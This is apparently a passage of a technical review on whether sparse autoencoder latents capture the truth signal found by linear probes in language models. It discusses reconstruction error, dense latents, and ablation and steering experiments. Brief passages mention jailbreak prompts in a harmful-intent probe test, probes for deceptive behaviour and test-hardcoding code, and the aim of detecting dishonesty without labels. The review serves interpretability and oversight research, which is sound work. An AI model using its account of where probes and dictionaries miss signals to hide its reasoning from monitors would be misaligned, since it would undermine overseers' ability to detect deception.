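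Training averages the gain over all tokens, so a latent's gain depends on how often its feature occurs as well as how strong it is. Suppose truth has a component of 2 on one token in 50, because few tokens complete a claim. With λ = 2, the average gain from a truth latent is 0.02 per token. A latent for a topic with a component of 4 on one token in 200 has an average gain of 0.045, more than twice as much, although the topic occurs a quarter as often.

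The gain from a dedicated truth latent is smaller still because most statements in ordinary text are true. Suppose the truth component is +1 after a true statement and −1 after a false one, and 90 percent of statements are true. A latent that fires at the end of every statement can include the average component, +0.8, in its decoder direction. This leaves an average squared error of only 0.36 for a truth latent to remove, compared with 1 if no other latent captured the average. Without a truth latent, the reconstruction would contain +0.8 after both true and false statements, and the whole difference between them would be in the reconstruction error.

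### Accurate probes for small signals

A probe's accuracy depends on the size of the truth component relative to other variation along the same direction, not relative to the whole activation. Suppose an activation has length 20 after subtracting the average, and truth adds +1 or −1 along a direction in which everything else varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two classes are then four standard deviations apart, which gives a probe an AUROC of 0.998, even though truth accounts for only 0.25 percent of the activation's squared length.

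An autoencoder that explains 80 percent of the squared length would still explain 79.75 percent if it lost the truth component entirely. Researchers would be unlikely to notice the difference.

A threshold can also weaken a truth latent without stopping it from firing entirely. If the latent in this example fires only when the component along its direction exceeds 1, it fires on half of the true statements and almost no false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the AUROC to 0.58. A search would find a poor truth latent even though its direction is exactly right.

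A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest latents, so whether a truth latent survives depends on how strong the others are. If 64 perpendicular latents together rebuild 80 percent of the squared length, their root-mean-square strength is about 2.2, so a truth latent with a strength of 1 could easily miss the top 64. Topic and syntax produce many strong components at the end of a sentence, where researchers usually look for truth.

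Small components of an activation can still affect what a model does. Tiwari and colleagues changed some of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's True or False answers by removing latents that made up 5.7 percent of the activation's length on average.

### Why high explained variance is weak evidence

Tiwari and colleagues' reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the original activations, and the error was 21 percent of the total in squared terms. The autoencoder therefore captured most of the activation, but it could still have missed a truth component worth 0.25 percent of the total, because the error was more than 80 times that size.

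In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from known features. The autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features. The features they recovered were the most highly activated ones. Real activations may have a different structure, but the threshold argument also implies that autoencoders would miss weak features.

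Explained variance is even less informative in models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain token positions. They can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score regardless of how it does on everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple correction:

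unexplained share outside the main direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w₁)

where w₁ is the main direction's share of the variance. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction. The table uses the formula to show how a dictionary that misses a fifth of that variance would score in five models.

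| Model | Main direction's share of the variance | Overall score of a dictionary that misses a fifth of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 94.0% |

These shares come from middle layers and include the first token of each text. When Delisle and Tan left out that token, the main direction's share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 to 3 percent, but in Qwen it was still 99.7 percent. Truth researchers should therefore measure reconstruction quality at the tokens where they apply the truth probe.

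To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the main direction before training and add it back to the finished reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9 percent in Qwen but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested, so most of the missing variance in those models evidently has another cause.

Large activations can also affect which latents a dictionary learns. An ordinary encoder scores a latent by an inner product, so doubling the length of an activation doubles the score even though its direction is unchanged. In the autoencoders that *Size Doesn't Matter* studies, latents compete for places across a whole batch of tokens, and long activations can take places from latents that match their own tokens better. Latents that rarely win a place receive little training. The paper's alternative encoder uses the score

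s = ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + b

up to a constant scale, where x is the centred activation, w is the latent's encoder direction, b is an offset and a is a learned exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary inner product, and 0 ignores length. Training settled on about 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent.

The encoder described earlier raised single-latent accuracy without changing reconstruction quality. Most of the improvement came from latents that had no counterpart in the standard dictionary. The standard dictionary's unmatched latents fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activation vectors as on the shortest quarter, so they seem to have detected vector length more than content. On the longest quarter, the standard dictionary's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original vectors.

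These results make it plausible that some dictionaries lack a truth latent because of their encoder. However, the new encoder's largest gains were in detecting languages and programming code, and the standard encoder was better on sentiment. Searching for truth latents with the new encoder would show whether it also helps detect truth.

### What the reconstruction error contains

If a dictionary leaves out the truth direction, the error should contain whatever the activation has along that direction. That part of the error would be a linear function of the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the error is linear in this sense, using 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each autoencoder, they fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations to make the prediction

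x − x̂ ≈ Bx

as accurate as possible, then tested it on about 97,000 others. The prediction explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors. A linear probe also predicted the squared length of the error, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance.

Engels and colleagues infer that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Shrinkage alone does not seem to explain the result, although the Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations. If it did, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

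The predictable error could contain a truth signal, but the overall figures cannot show whether it does. In the example above, a completely lost truth component would make up about 1 percent of the squared error, so it would barely change how predictable the error is. Engels and colleagues did not test particular concepts such as truth.

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. A larger dictionary could therefore learn a truth direction that a smaller one had left in its linear error. But when they extrapolated the trend, some linear error remained even in very large dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

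Another way to look for truth would be to train a second autoencoder on the reconstruction error and compare its latents with a truth direction. Engels and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The autoencoder for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. The linear part probably contains more of the features that the first dictionary missed.

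### Signals that are almost always present

The model might also represent something related to truth on almost every token, which would conflict with the assumption that features are sparse. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, a text's truthfulness helps predict what comes next, so a running estimate of it could be useful throughout the text, not only where a statement ends. An autoencoder would have to use an active latent for this signal at nearly every token or leave the signal out.

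Dictionaries do learn some signals of this kind. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than one trained after removing an equally large set of non-dense latents. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations rather than being just a product of training the autoencoder.

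Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as expected for a signal that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Sun and colleagues identified pairs and single latents that track, among other things, position in a text, parts of speech and the first letter of the next word. Truth is not one of their categories, but they explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

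The activation of one pair of dense latents correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. High entropy can mean that the model doesn't know an answer, but it can also mean that a sentence has many reasonable continuations. A latent that tracks entropy could therefore predict wrong answers on some datasets without representing correctness.

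Other pairs seem to change meaning with the context. A pair at layer 12 appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with this pair, a language model judged 4 percent of the results unclear when given examples from the same text, and 71 percent unclear when given examples from other texts. If truth used directions like these, a latent could be informative within one conversation but useless across a dataset.

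A search can miss a dense truth latent even if the dictionary contains one. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, excluded latents that fired on more than 2 percent of ordinary tokens. Smith and colleagues changed the training penalty to discourage latents that fire on more than about 10 percent of tokens, which largely eliminated them with only slightly worse reconstruction. This change may make a dictionary easier to interpret, but it would also discourage a latent for a truth signal that is always present. Dense latents can also mix several signals. Sun and colleagues note that dense signals occur together so often that the latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions.

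### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested for lost information by training one linear probe on activations and another on sparse autoencoder reconstructions of those activations. The probes detected harmful intent in a user's request, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get past a model's refusals. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a count of its words. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous requests.

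The probe on the activations had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on every set. The table shows how much worse the probe on the reconstructions did, apparently measured as a difference in AUROC.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar kinds of prompt, the reconstructions kept almost all the information the probe needed. On new kinds, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.95. Smith and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder discards relevant information. But the probe could instead have learned directions in the reconstructions that worked only for the original prompts. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the new kinds of prompt would distinguish the two explanations, because the new probe would do well if the information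 were still there.

Lost information only partly explains why the latents did badly. Single latents could not fit even the training prompts, while the probe on the reconstructions fitted them almost perfectly. The signal for these prompts was therefore still in the reconstructions, but no single latent captured it. A probe on about 20 latents could fit the training set but still did worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt.

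Smith and colleagues suspected that the original autoencoder had been trained on too little relevant text, because its training data contained no responses written by the chat model. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap between latents and ordinary probes, but reduced the loss from reconstruction by only a fifth on new kinds of prompt. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from concentrating the signal in fewer latents.

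Smith and colleagues also tried adding the probe's own training prompts to the chat data, and reinitialising some latents so they could learn something new. Neither change helped significantly, although the results were noisy. If the main problem were rarity in the training text or a shortage of free latents, at least one of these changes should probably have helped.

The same could hold for truth, but harmful intent is a different kind of target because what counts as harmful depends partly on human judgment. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. They cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than latents did.

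### Probing the activation, the reconstruction and the error

To tell whether the truth signal is missing from the reconstruction or just split across several latents, a researcher can train separate probes on each statement's activation x, its reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂. All three vectors have the same number of coordinates, so the probes can use the same method and settings. The researcher should test each probe on new topics and on both affirmative and negated statements.

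| State of the truth signal | Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the error | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Close to guessing | About as good as on the activation | Neither single latents nor groups work |
| Kept but split | About as good as on the activation | Could be good or bad | Groups work, single latents do not |
| Partly lost | Worse than on the activation | Better than guessing | Groups work less well than the ordinary probe |
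| Kept in one latent | About as good as on the activation | Could be good or bad | One latent works |

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains why a good reconstruction cannot rule out a truth signal split across latents. In a linear autoencoder, rotating the latents and the decoder together leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose one latent is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so its AUROC is 1, and a second varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 2. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent has an AUROC of 0.76, but a probe that uses both still reaches 1. Sparse autoencoders can spread a signal over latents in a similar way, although they do not allow arbitrary rotations because their latents must be sparse and cannot be negative.

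A probe can classify well from the error even when the reconstruction keeps most of the signal. With an L1 penalty of λ = 2, a latent reconstructs 3 units of a 4-unit component, leaving 1 unit in the error. A probe could classify well from either vector, because AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores. The calculation suggested earlier for measuring absorption can also measure how much of the signal is in each vector. The sum of all the latents' shares is the share in the reconstruction, and the rest is in the error. In this example, if the probe's direction points along the component, three quarters of the signal is in the reconstruction. In the earlier example where a latent fires at the end of every statement, all of the signal is in the error.

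The test must use latents or reconstructions after the encoder applies its threshold. Before the threshold, each latent's value is a linear function of the activation, and there are many more latents than the activation has coordinates. A probe on all these raw values can usually use all the information in the activation, so it cannot show what sparsity removes.

A useful control would be to train the truth probe on an equally accurate reconstruction from another method, such as one that keeps just enough principal components to explain the same share of the variance. If the probe did equally badly on that reconstruction, the loss would be typical of compression in general, whereas a much better result would mean the sparse autoencoder is unusually bad at preserving the truth signal.

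Researchers can also test whether the model can still use the reconstruction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how well, on average, the model still predicted ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave better results than early and middle ones, while in GPT-2 small the layer made much less difference. Average performance could stay high even if the model lost the ability to judge whether statements are true. A test for that ability would make the same replacement while the model judges statements, and compare its accuracy with that of the unmodified model.

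### Indirect evidence about truth

The evidence on truth and correctness comes from latents rather than this three-way test, and it suggests that dictionaries usually keep much of the signal. On everyday physical tasks, for example, Kantamneni and colleagues' probes on 128 latents did nearly as well as probes on the whole activation. The small difference could come from the latents they left out of the probe, so it doesn't show that the dictionary lost anything.

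Tiwari and colleagues provide some evidence that the latents also contain part of a truth probe's score. Removing a small group of latents aligned with the probe shifted its output by 24 percent. But this figure includes any change in the score, even one that is the same for true and false statements. The change in the gap between the scores of true and false statements would show how much of the truth signal passes through those latents.

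Results for faithfulness to documents are similar. Xiong and colleagues replaced the latents in their RAGLens detector with the ordinary coordinates of Llama2-7B's activations. The two versions performed about equally well with many selected dimensions, but the latents performed better with few, especially on the two datasets that cover a single task. The autoencoder therefore seems to have concentrated the signal without losing much of it. However, as described earlier, RAGLens was less accurate when it used the values after the threshold, so the sparse code may have lost more signal than the comparison with ordinary activations suggests.

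## Whether the latents aligned with a truth probe drive the model's answers

The latents closest to a truth probe's direction often differ from those that most affect a model's answers. A latent can contribute to the probe's score without changing anything later layers use, and latents pointing well away from the probe's direction can still change the answer. The most direct evidence comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who removed small sets of latents from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and counted how many of its True or False answers changed.

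### Interventions on the whole direction

Alignment with a truth direction gives little reason to expect a latent to affect a model's answers unless changing the direction itself affects them. Results for whole directions are mixed. *MURANO* (2026), an interpretability software paper, repeats one of Marks and Tegmark's tests on LLaMA-2-13B. The direction is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, computed from statements about cities and their negations. Adding this vector to the activations for false statements closed 88 percent of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, and subtracting it from those for true statements closed 98 percent. Marks and Tegmark had reported 85 and 97 percent.

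General truth directions seem to affect a model's answers less than directions specific to one domain. Ying and colleagues changed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions, and the domain-specific directions improved its preference for correct answers much more. The effect was larger where the model was already confident, so the intervention mostly reinforced what the model already knew rather than correcting its mistakes.

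Two other experiments found no reliable effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, including a probe's weights and the difference of means. All seven directions changed the model's outputs, but none consistently changed its success on new questions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe detected truth without error, but steering along its direction by up to 8.6 percent of a typical activation's length produced no steady trend in how often the model answered truthfully. One of these tests started with no truthful answers, so it could only have detected an increase.

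### Removing 16 latents at a time

Tiwari and colleagues used 1,600 statements from twelve datasets, six affirmative and six negated, about cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general facts. They prompted the model to answer incorrectly. Their probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, fitted at layer 20. It separated true from false statements under this prompt with an AUROC of 0.98. The dictionary came from Gemma Scope and had 16,384 latents.

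They ranked the latents in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of each decoder direction's projection on the probe direction w:

|w · dᵢ|

If all decoder directions have the same length, this is the same as ranking by absolute cosine. The model ranking used the average size of the gradient

|∂M / ∂fᵢ|

where fᵢ is the latent's strength and M is the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False". A large gradient means that a small change in the latent's strength would change M a lot.

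Ranking latents by alignment with the probe and ranking them by the model's sensitivity gave mostly different results. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings. The top 200 shared 22, compared with 2.44 expected by chance. The shared fraction stayed between 11 and 14 percent, and the rank correlation across the dictionary was 0.10. A latent's alignment with the probe therefore only weakly predicts how sensitive the model is to it.

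Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the contributions of 16 latents at a time from the activation at the last token and let the model answer. They had to look well below the top 16 of each list to find 16 latents that ranked high on both. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen using alignment and activation strength | 17.6% | 40% |
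| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1 percent of answers. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the changes do not come from incoherent output. Removing the most aligned latents took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the latents high in both rankings, so the size of the intervention does not explain the differences either.

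The most effective set of latents came from a method that didn't use the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues gave each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few latents as possible. Of the 16 latents they selected this way and removed, only three were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. So the probe did help find latents that affect the model's answers, once the selection also accounted for how strongly they fire.

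### Why projection alone misleads

A probe's score on a reconstructed activation is, apart from a constant, a sum over the latents:

w · x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Ranking latents by projection can put a latent that contributes nothing to this sum above one that does contribute. For example, a latent with a projection of 0.5 that never fires contributes 0, but it ranks above a latent with a projection of 0.1 that fires at a strength of 20 and contributes 2.

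The effect on the answer has a similar form. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to the activation. Removing latent i changes M by roughly

−fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

so the effect depends on the latent's strength and on its projection on g, which need not point in the same direction as w. Suppose M is 1.5, so that the model answers "True". The table shows what happens after removing each of four invented latents.

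| Latent | Projection on probe | Strength | Contribution to probe's score | Projection on g | New value of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

Only B and D change the answer to "False", although A and C are the most aligned with the probe. Weighting by strength rules out A, but it keeps C, which affects only the probe's output, and misses D, which the probe doesn't detect. Finding D requires the gradient or an intervention.

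Like the probe ranking, the gradient ranking ignores whether a latent fires. Its correlation with the latents' average strength was only 0.07, which helps explain why removing the 16 latents with the highest gradients changed so few answers. Both rankings also ignore sign, so a set can contain latents that push towards "True" and others that push towards "False", and the effects of removing them partly cancel. Tiwari and colleagues saw this when they removed more of the latents that ranked high on both lists. The share of changed answers rose to 31 percent at 96 latents, then fell to 10 percent at 126.

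Strength is also complicated because the selection that worked best was trained to reproduce the probe's whole score, not just the gap between true and false statements. It may therefore include latents that fire equally on both, and removing one of these would push all the answers the same way. The shares suggested earlier for measuring absorption avoid this problem because they compare matched true and false statements.

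### Why the answers changed from True to False

Removing latents that carry a truth signal did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these latents supply evidence for "True", so removing them moves the model towards "False" whatever the correct answer is.

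Changing an answer from "true" to "false" makes it incorrect if the statement is true and the model had ignored the instruction to lie, but correct if the statement is false and the model had lied. Accuracy fell because the first case was much more common. The 90 changes produced a net loss of 58 correct answers, so 74 were from correct to incorrect and 16 were from incorrect to correct.

The ratio of 86 to 4 makes the effect look more one-sided than it is, because the model answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times before the intervention. Removing the latents changed 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones.

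At least 70 of the 86 changes from "True" to "False" were on true statements, as expected if the latents fire more strongly when a statement is true. But latents that merely promote the word "True" could produce the same pattern. The instruction to lie pushes the model towards "False" on true statements, so it may be less sure of its "True" answers to them, which would make those answers easier to change to "False". Repeating the test with the letters A and B in place of "True" and "False", as described earlier for latents that mention truth, would help separate these explanations.

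The share of changed answers is also an insensitive measure for a model that says "True" so often. If an intervention erased all information about truth and the model then called every statement true, only 11 percent of its answers would change. A better measure would be how much the intervention changes the difference between the average M on true statements and the average M on false ones.

The effect varied by topic. In a sample of 70 statements from each dataset, removing the 16 latents changed 24 percent of answers about Spanish translations, but none about affirmative animal classifications or negated claims about inventors. Across all the datasets combined, it changed 10.5 percent of answers for affirmative statements and 5.7 percent for negated ones. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model is more confident on some topics, so a small intervention doesn't change its answer. The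 latents could also be less general than the truth direction, which applies to both affirmative and negated statements.

### Why they left out logistic regression

Tiwari and colleagues did not use a logistic regression probe for the main experiment because the list of latents most aligned with it depends on an arbitrary setting, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Long and colleagues had trained such a probe without regularisation. Tiwari and colleagues retrained it with three penalty strengths and compared the 30 latents with the largest weights. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either.

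| Penalty | Jaccard index with the unpenalised list | Shared latents out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (C = 1) | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium (C = 0.1) | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong (C = 0.01) | 0.07 | 4 |

Training accuracy was at least 98 percent at every setting, so it could not be used to choose between the lists. Bürger and colleagues' direction has no such setting.

Part of the problem is that an unpenalised probe may not have a definite solution. *RAPTOR* (2026) notes that a linear probe can often separate a model's labelled activations almost perfectly. When the separation is perfect, doubling the weights always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimise it and the result depends on when training stops. Adding a penalty on large weights restores a finite solution.

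Small training sets make matters worse, because an unpenalised probe can give large weights to directions that have nothing to do with the label. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows this for linear regression, where the weight on a direction uncorrelated with the others is

weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the direction's covariance with the label in a sample of n activations, σ² is its variance and λ is the penalty. With 400 examples and a label with a standard deviation of 1, chance alone typically gives c a size of σ/20. Without a penalty, a direction with σ = 1 then gets a weight of about 0.05, while one with σ = 0.01 gets a weight of about 5. With λ/n = 0.1, these weights fall to about 0.045 and 0.005.

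As the penalty grows, the probe turns towards the direction of covariance with the label, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two class means. Changing the penalty therefore moves the probe between two vectors, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that the vector that reads a concept best is not necessarily the best for an intervention.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar instability when they changed the training data. They trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for logistic regression weights, but 0.99 for the difference of means. A low cosine between a latent and a logistic regression probe therefore means little unless it stays low across penalties and training samples.

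### Limits of the experiment

The main results come from one model, one layer, one dictionary and a prompt that tells the model to lie. A model may use truth differently when it answers honestly. An independent replication on other models would be useful. Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random samples, and each time latents high in both rankings changed more answers than the same number of latents aligned only with the probe.

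The difference was smaller when they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 latents high in both rankings changed 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for latents aligned only with the probe and 1.0 percent for random ones. Alignment with the probe evidently helps identify latents that affect the answers, even on new statements.

The random sets are a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given token. If 100 of the 16,384 latents are active, a random set of 16 has only about a 9 percent chance of including any of them, so removing the set usually changes nothing. Random sets of active latents that make up the same share of the activation would be a fairer comparison.

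An additional experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows why researchers should check the reconstruction first. They applied their method to a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The reconstruction preserved only 26 percent of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 selected latents changed 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1 percent on the original activations. The latents explained the part of the signal that the dictionary had captured, but the probe's predictions on the original activations hardly depended on that part.

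Sixteen latents were enough to change the truth probe's score on the original activations by 40 percent, so the dictionary had captured a substantial part of the probe.

### Single latents for correctness

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, found that removing individual latents had almost no effect on correctness. They trained dictionaries with 4 to 16 times as many latents as the 4,096 coordinates of an activation, then removed 300 latents one at a time while the model answered multiple-choice questions. They chose these latents either for their correlation with correctness or for the product of their alignment with a probe and their average strength.

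The effects on accuracy and calibration error were negligible. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changed by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Strengthening many latents together did not help either. Strengthening the 128 that had seemed most beneficial lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and raised calibration error by 0.14. A probe on the whole activation, however, improved accuracy by 10 percent on average across three models.

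Miao and colleagues conclude that correctness is spread across many latents, but their experiments on the probe and on the latents test different things. They used the probe's output to adjust the model's answer probabilities directly, without changing its activations, which can improve accuracy even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. The experiments on latents changed the model's activations and so tested whether the model uses those latents.

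The probe's target may also have favoured latents that the model doesn't use. For each answer option, the probe predicted the difference between the ideal probability (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the probability the model gave. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9, only 0.1 is left to predict. Latents that correlate with this remainder contain information that the model's answer did not fully reflect, so removing them would probably not change the answer much. A search for latents that correlate with correctness itself might give a different result.

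### What other methods find

The latents that contribute to a truth probe's score seem to overlap with those that contribute to the model's output more than the latents for some other concepts do. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to trace which latents in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. They then removed latents that appeared in only one of these groups or in both.

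| Latents removed | Truth probe's score | Next token changed (truth) | Toxicity probe's score | Next token changed (toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed only to the probe | Fell by 29% | 25% | Fell by 60% | 0% |
| Contributed only to the next token | Almost unchanged | 100% | Almost unchanged | 100% |
| Contributed to both | Fell by 93% | 67% | Fell by 64% | 38% |

Most of the truth probe's score depended on latents that also affected the next token. This fits the results of Tiwari and colleagues, since tracing contributions takes a latent's strength into account. However, a latent can change the next token without changing the model's judgement about the statement. The latents behind the truth probe's score were also narrow. One of the most informative responded to the names of cities and countries, and another to factual claims in the style of news reports.

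Some researchers consider alignment with a probe a good sign for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studied sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. The latents with the highest cosines to a probe consistently ranked among the highest on standard statistics for choosing steering latents, but this ranking does not measure their effect on behaviour. In another test, some sets made up of the top 50 latents and 50 drawn at random from the next 100 steered better than the top 100.

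The probe's direction could also be a poor steering vector on its own. Liu and colleagues report that, on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, steering with the probe's direction raised the success rate from 41.1 percent to only 42.4 percent, while steering with the difference of means raised it to 60.3 percent. In Llama-2-7B, however, the probe's direction did slightly better than the difference of means.

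A latent's effect on the output can also differ from what activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents in two Gemma 2 models on whether they fire on the words their decoder direction promotes, and separately on whether strengthening them makes the model produce those words. Few latents scored high on both. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where Tiwari and colleagues worked, keeping only latents with a high second score raised the average result on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546. These latents represented ordinary concepts, but a truth latent might affect later judgements without promoting any particular word.

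### How latents compare with labelled directions

Single latents can control a model about as well as directions found with labels, at least in a simple task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two names first appear.

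They built a supervised dictionary by averaging the activations for each value of an attribute and subtracting the overall average. To change "Mary" to "Alex", they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Alex". They counted an edit as successful if the model predicted the same next token as it did when they inserted activations from a sentence that contained "Alex". With sparse autoencoders, they made the same edits by removing one latent and adding another.

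Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders and gated ones, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, were competitive when trained on sentences from this task. L1 autoencoders trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues also found that latents chosen for how well they reproduced the target activation generally worked better than those chosen for firing on the right names.

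The TopK autoencoders were tested under favourable conditions, with three active latents per activation to match the three attributes. A truth latent would have to be learned from general text and compete with many other features. The method would still suit truth well. A researcher could compute a supervised truth vector from matched statements, use it to edit "Paris is in Egypt" towards "Paris is in France", and test whether exchanging one or two latents changes the model's verdict equally often. If the supervised vector worked and the latents did not, the problem would be the dictionary or the choice of latents.

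### What a cosine shows about use

How much a latent's alignment with a probe reveals about its effect on the answer depends on whether the probe itself points along a direction that affects the answer. Let ρ be the cosine between the latent and the probe, and r the cosine between the probe and the gradient g. Geometry alone then restricts the cosine between the latent and the gradient to the range

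ρr ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − r²))

| Latent and probe (ρ) | Probe and gradient (r) | Possible cosine between latent and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.87 to 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.25 to 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.15 to 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

A latent with low cosine similarity to the probe may still have a large effect on the model's answers, either because it fires strongly or because it points along a part of the gradient that the probe does not capture. For instance, steering with the latents for unknown names changed how often models refused to answer, although those latents cannot distinguish true statements from false ones.

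A high cosine between a latent and the probe supports a prediction about behaviour only if changing activations along the probe's direction affects the answers and the latent fires on the statements in question. Even then, the gradient describes only small changes, and removing a latent completely can have a different effect. Cosines are useful for choosing which latents to test, preferably weighted by how much more strongly each latent fires on true statements than on false ones, but showing that the model relies on a latent requires an intervention.

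## What a mismatch means for finding honesty-related features without labels

Researchers who want to know whether a model is honest usually lack labels for the cases that matter most, because it is hard to tell what a model was trying to do when it gave an answer. If dictionaries contained a clean truth latent, researchers would have some reason to hope that dictionaries also contained clean latents for honesty and deception, which they could find without labels. The mismatches between latents and truth probes weaken that hope to a degree that depends on what causes them.

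### What each cause implies for a search

If the probe is narrow, a mismatch is weak evidence about the dictionary, which could still contain a general latent. A search without labels might find that latent, but the researcher would need varied labelled examples to recognise it.

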